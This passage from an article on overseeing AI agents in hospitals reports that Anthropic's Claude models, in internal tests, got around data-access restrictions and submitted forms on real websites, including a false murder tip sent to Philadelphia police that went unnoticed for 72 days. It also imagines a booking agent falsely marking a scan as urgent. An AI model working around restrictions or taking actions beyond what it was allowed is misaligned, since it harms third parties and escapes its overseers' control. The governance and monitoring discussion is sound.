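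AI agents have already exceeded their tasks. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which the company's Claude models got around restrictions on access to data or submitted forms they should not have on real websites, some of them run by American government agencies. Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than security incidents it had reported earlier. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026), most were examples of what Anthropic calls persistence, in which Claude could not complete a task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

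In July, a model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder while inventing and performing practice tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The police website marked the tip as spam, and it never reached investigators. Geo News' *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that the model had been told not to create accounts or submit anything destructive, but had not been told to avoid submitting forms.

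The people who ran the test had not foreseen the false tip, so a better list of prohibitions might have prevented it. The workarounds are more troubling because the restrictions were already there. Hospital agents will often meet similar obstacles. If an insurer has not approved a scan, for example, an agent trying to book it might mark the request as urgent, which could delay other patients. The safest response is to make it technically impossible for the agent to change a request's urgency, instead of only telling it not to.

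The models had much more freedom in the tests than a hospital would give an agent that books appointments, so the results do not indicate how often such things would happen in a clinic. However, the tests show that written instructions can fail even at a company that specialises in AI.

Liao worries that we may be unable to stop an algorithm, but we may also not know that it needs stopping. During an internal test, an Anthropic model sent a fake murder tip to Philadelphia police on 18 July, and Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). Anthropic could have stopped the test at any time, and did so once it found the problem, but for 72 days nobody knew there was a problem. Anthropic told the police nine days after the discovery, and they called the delay in detecting and reporting the incident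 unacceptable. The company has since turned off live internet access in its internal tests until it is confident that its monitoring catches such behaviour.

### What hospitals could do

Liao and Blumenthal-Barby want each health system to have a standing body with ethical, clinical and technical expertise and the authority to approve, restrict, suspend or withdraw an AI system. They report that only 18% of health systems have an organisation-wide AI governance strategy. They also recommend continuous monitoring, with plans for handling incidents and a way for clinicians to report failures without being punished. They think professional associations should require members to show that they understand AI's limitations, and hospitals should write audit rights, incident reporting and liability into their contracts.

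Monitoring matters most, because the other measures depend on someone noticing a problem. In the Philadelphia case, a contract that required prompt reporting could have shortened the nine days but not the 72 days.

Reviewing a sample of calls, much as Utah plans to review a sample of prescriptions, would miss a harm that shows up only across many calls. If 60% of patients book a cancer screening when a nurse phones them and 57% do when an agent phones, every call might sound fine, yet 3,000 fewer people would book per 100,000 calls. To have a good chance of detecting that difference, a hospital would need to randomly assign about 4,200 patients to each kind of caller and compare the results. That is feasible for a large health system but probably not for a small clinic, so the companies that sell agents should run such trials and publish the results.

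Requiring clinicians to understand AI would help a tumour board more than it would help the woman with heart failure, because no clinician hears her call unless the agent brings one in. A fixed rule would protect her better. *Six Interventions for the Responsible and Ethical Implementation of Medical AI Agents* (Bisson, Voelker and colleagues, 2026) proposes explicit conditions for human override, among other measures. A hospital could apply this by sending every patient who mentions breathlessness to a nurse, whatever the agent concludes. This would cause some unnecessary transfers, but the hospital would have decided in advance when a person steps in.

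Contracts matter because hospitals cannot easily examine a company's agent themselves. Liao and Blumenthal-Barby point out that health systems have cut the average time to buy an AI system from 8.0 months to 6.6, which leaves less time for review. But the shorter period may not be a problem if the hospital can keep testing the system afterwards and leave the contract without a heavy penalty.

The power to suspend a system is the most important one they propose, but it is easy to overestimate. Officials in Arkansas could have stopped the home-care algorithm but defended it in court. A hospital committee would have more expertise, but it would still work for the organisation that saves money by using the agent. Including patients and outside clinicians on the committee would help.

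The committee also needs staff who can take over if it suspends the agent. Of the 96 organisations in Black Book Research's survey that described a live agent in detail, 53.1% said they had avoided or postponed hiring and 13.5% said they had eliminated occupied jobs. If a hospital no longer has the nurses to make follow-up calls, nobody will phone the patients while the agent is suspended, so the committee may leave a flawed agent running because suspending it would be worse. To be able to suspend the agent, the hospital has to keep enough nurses to phone at least the patients at highest risk, and it should count their pay as part of the agent's cost.
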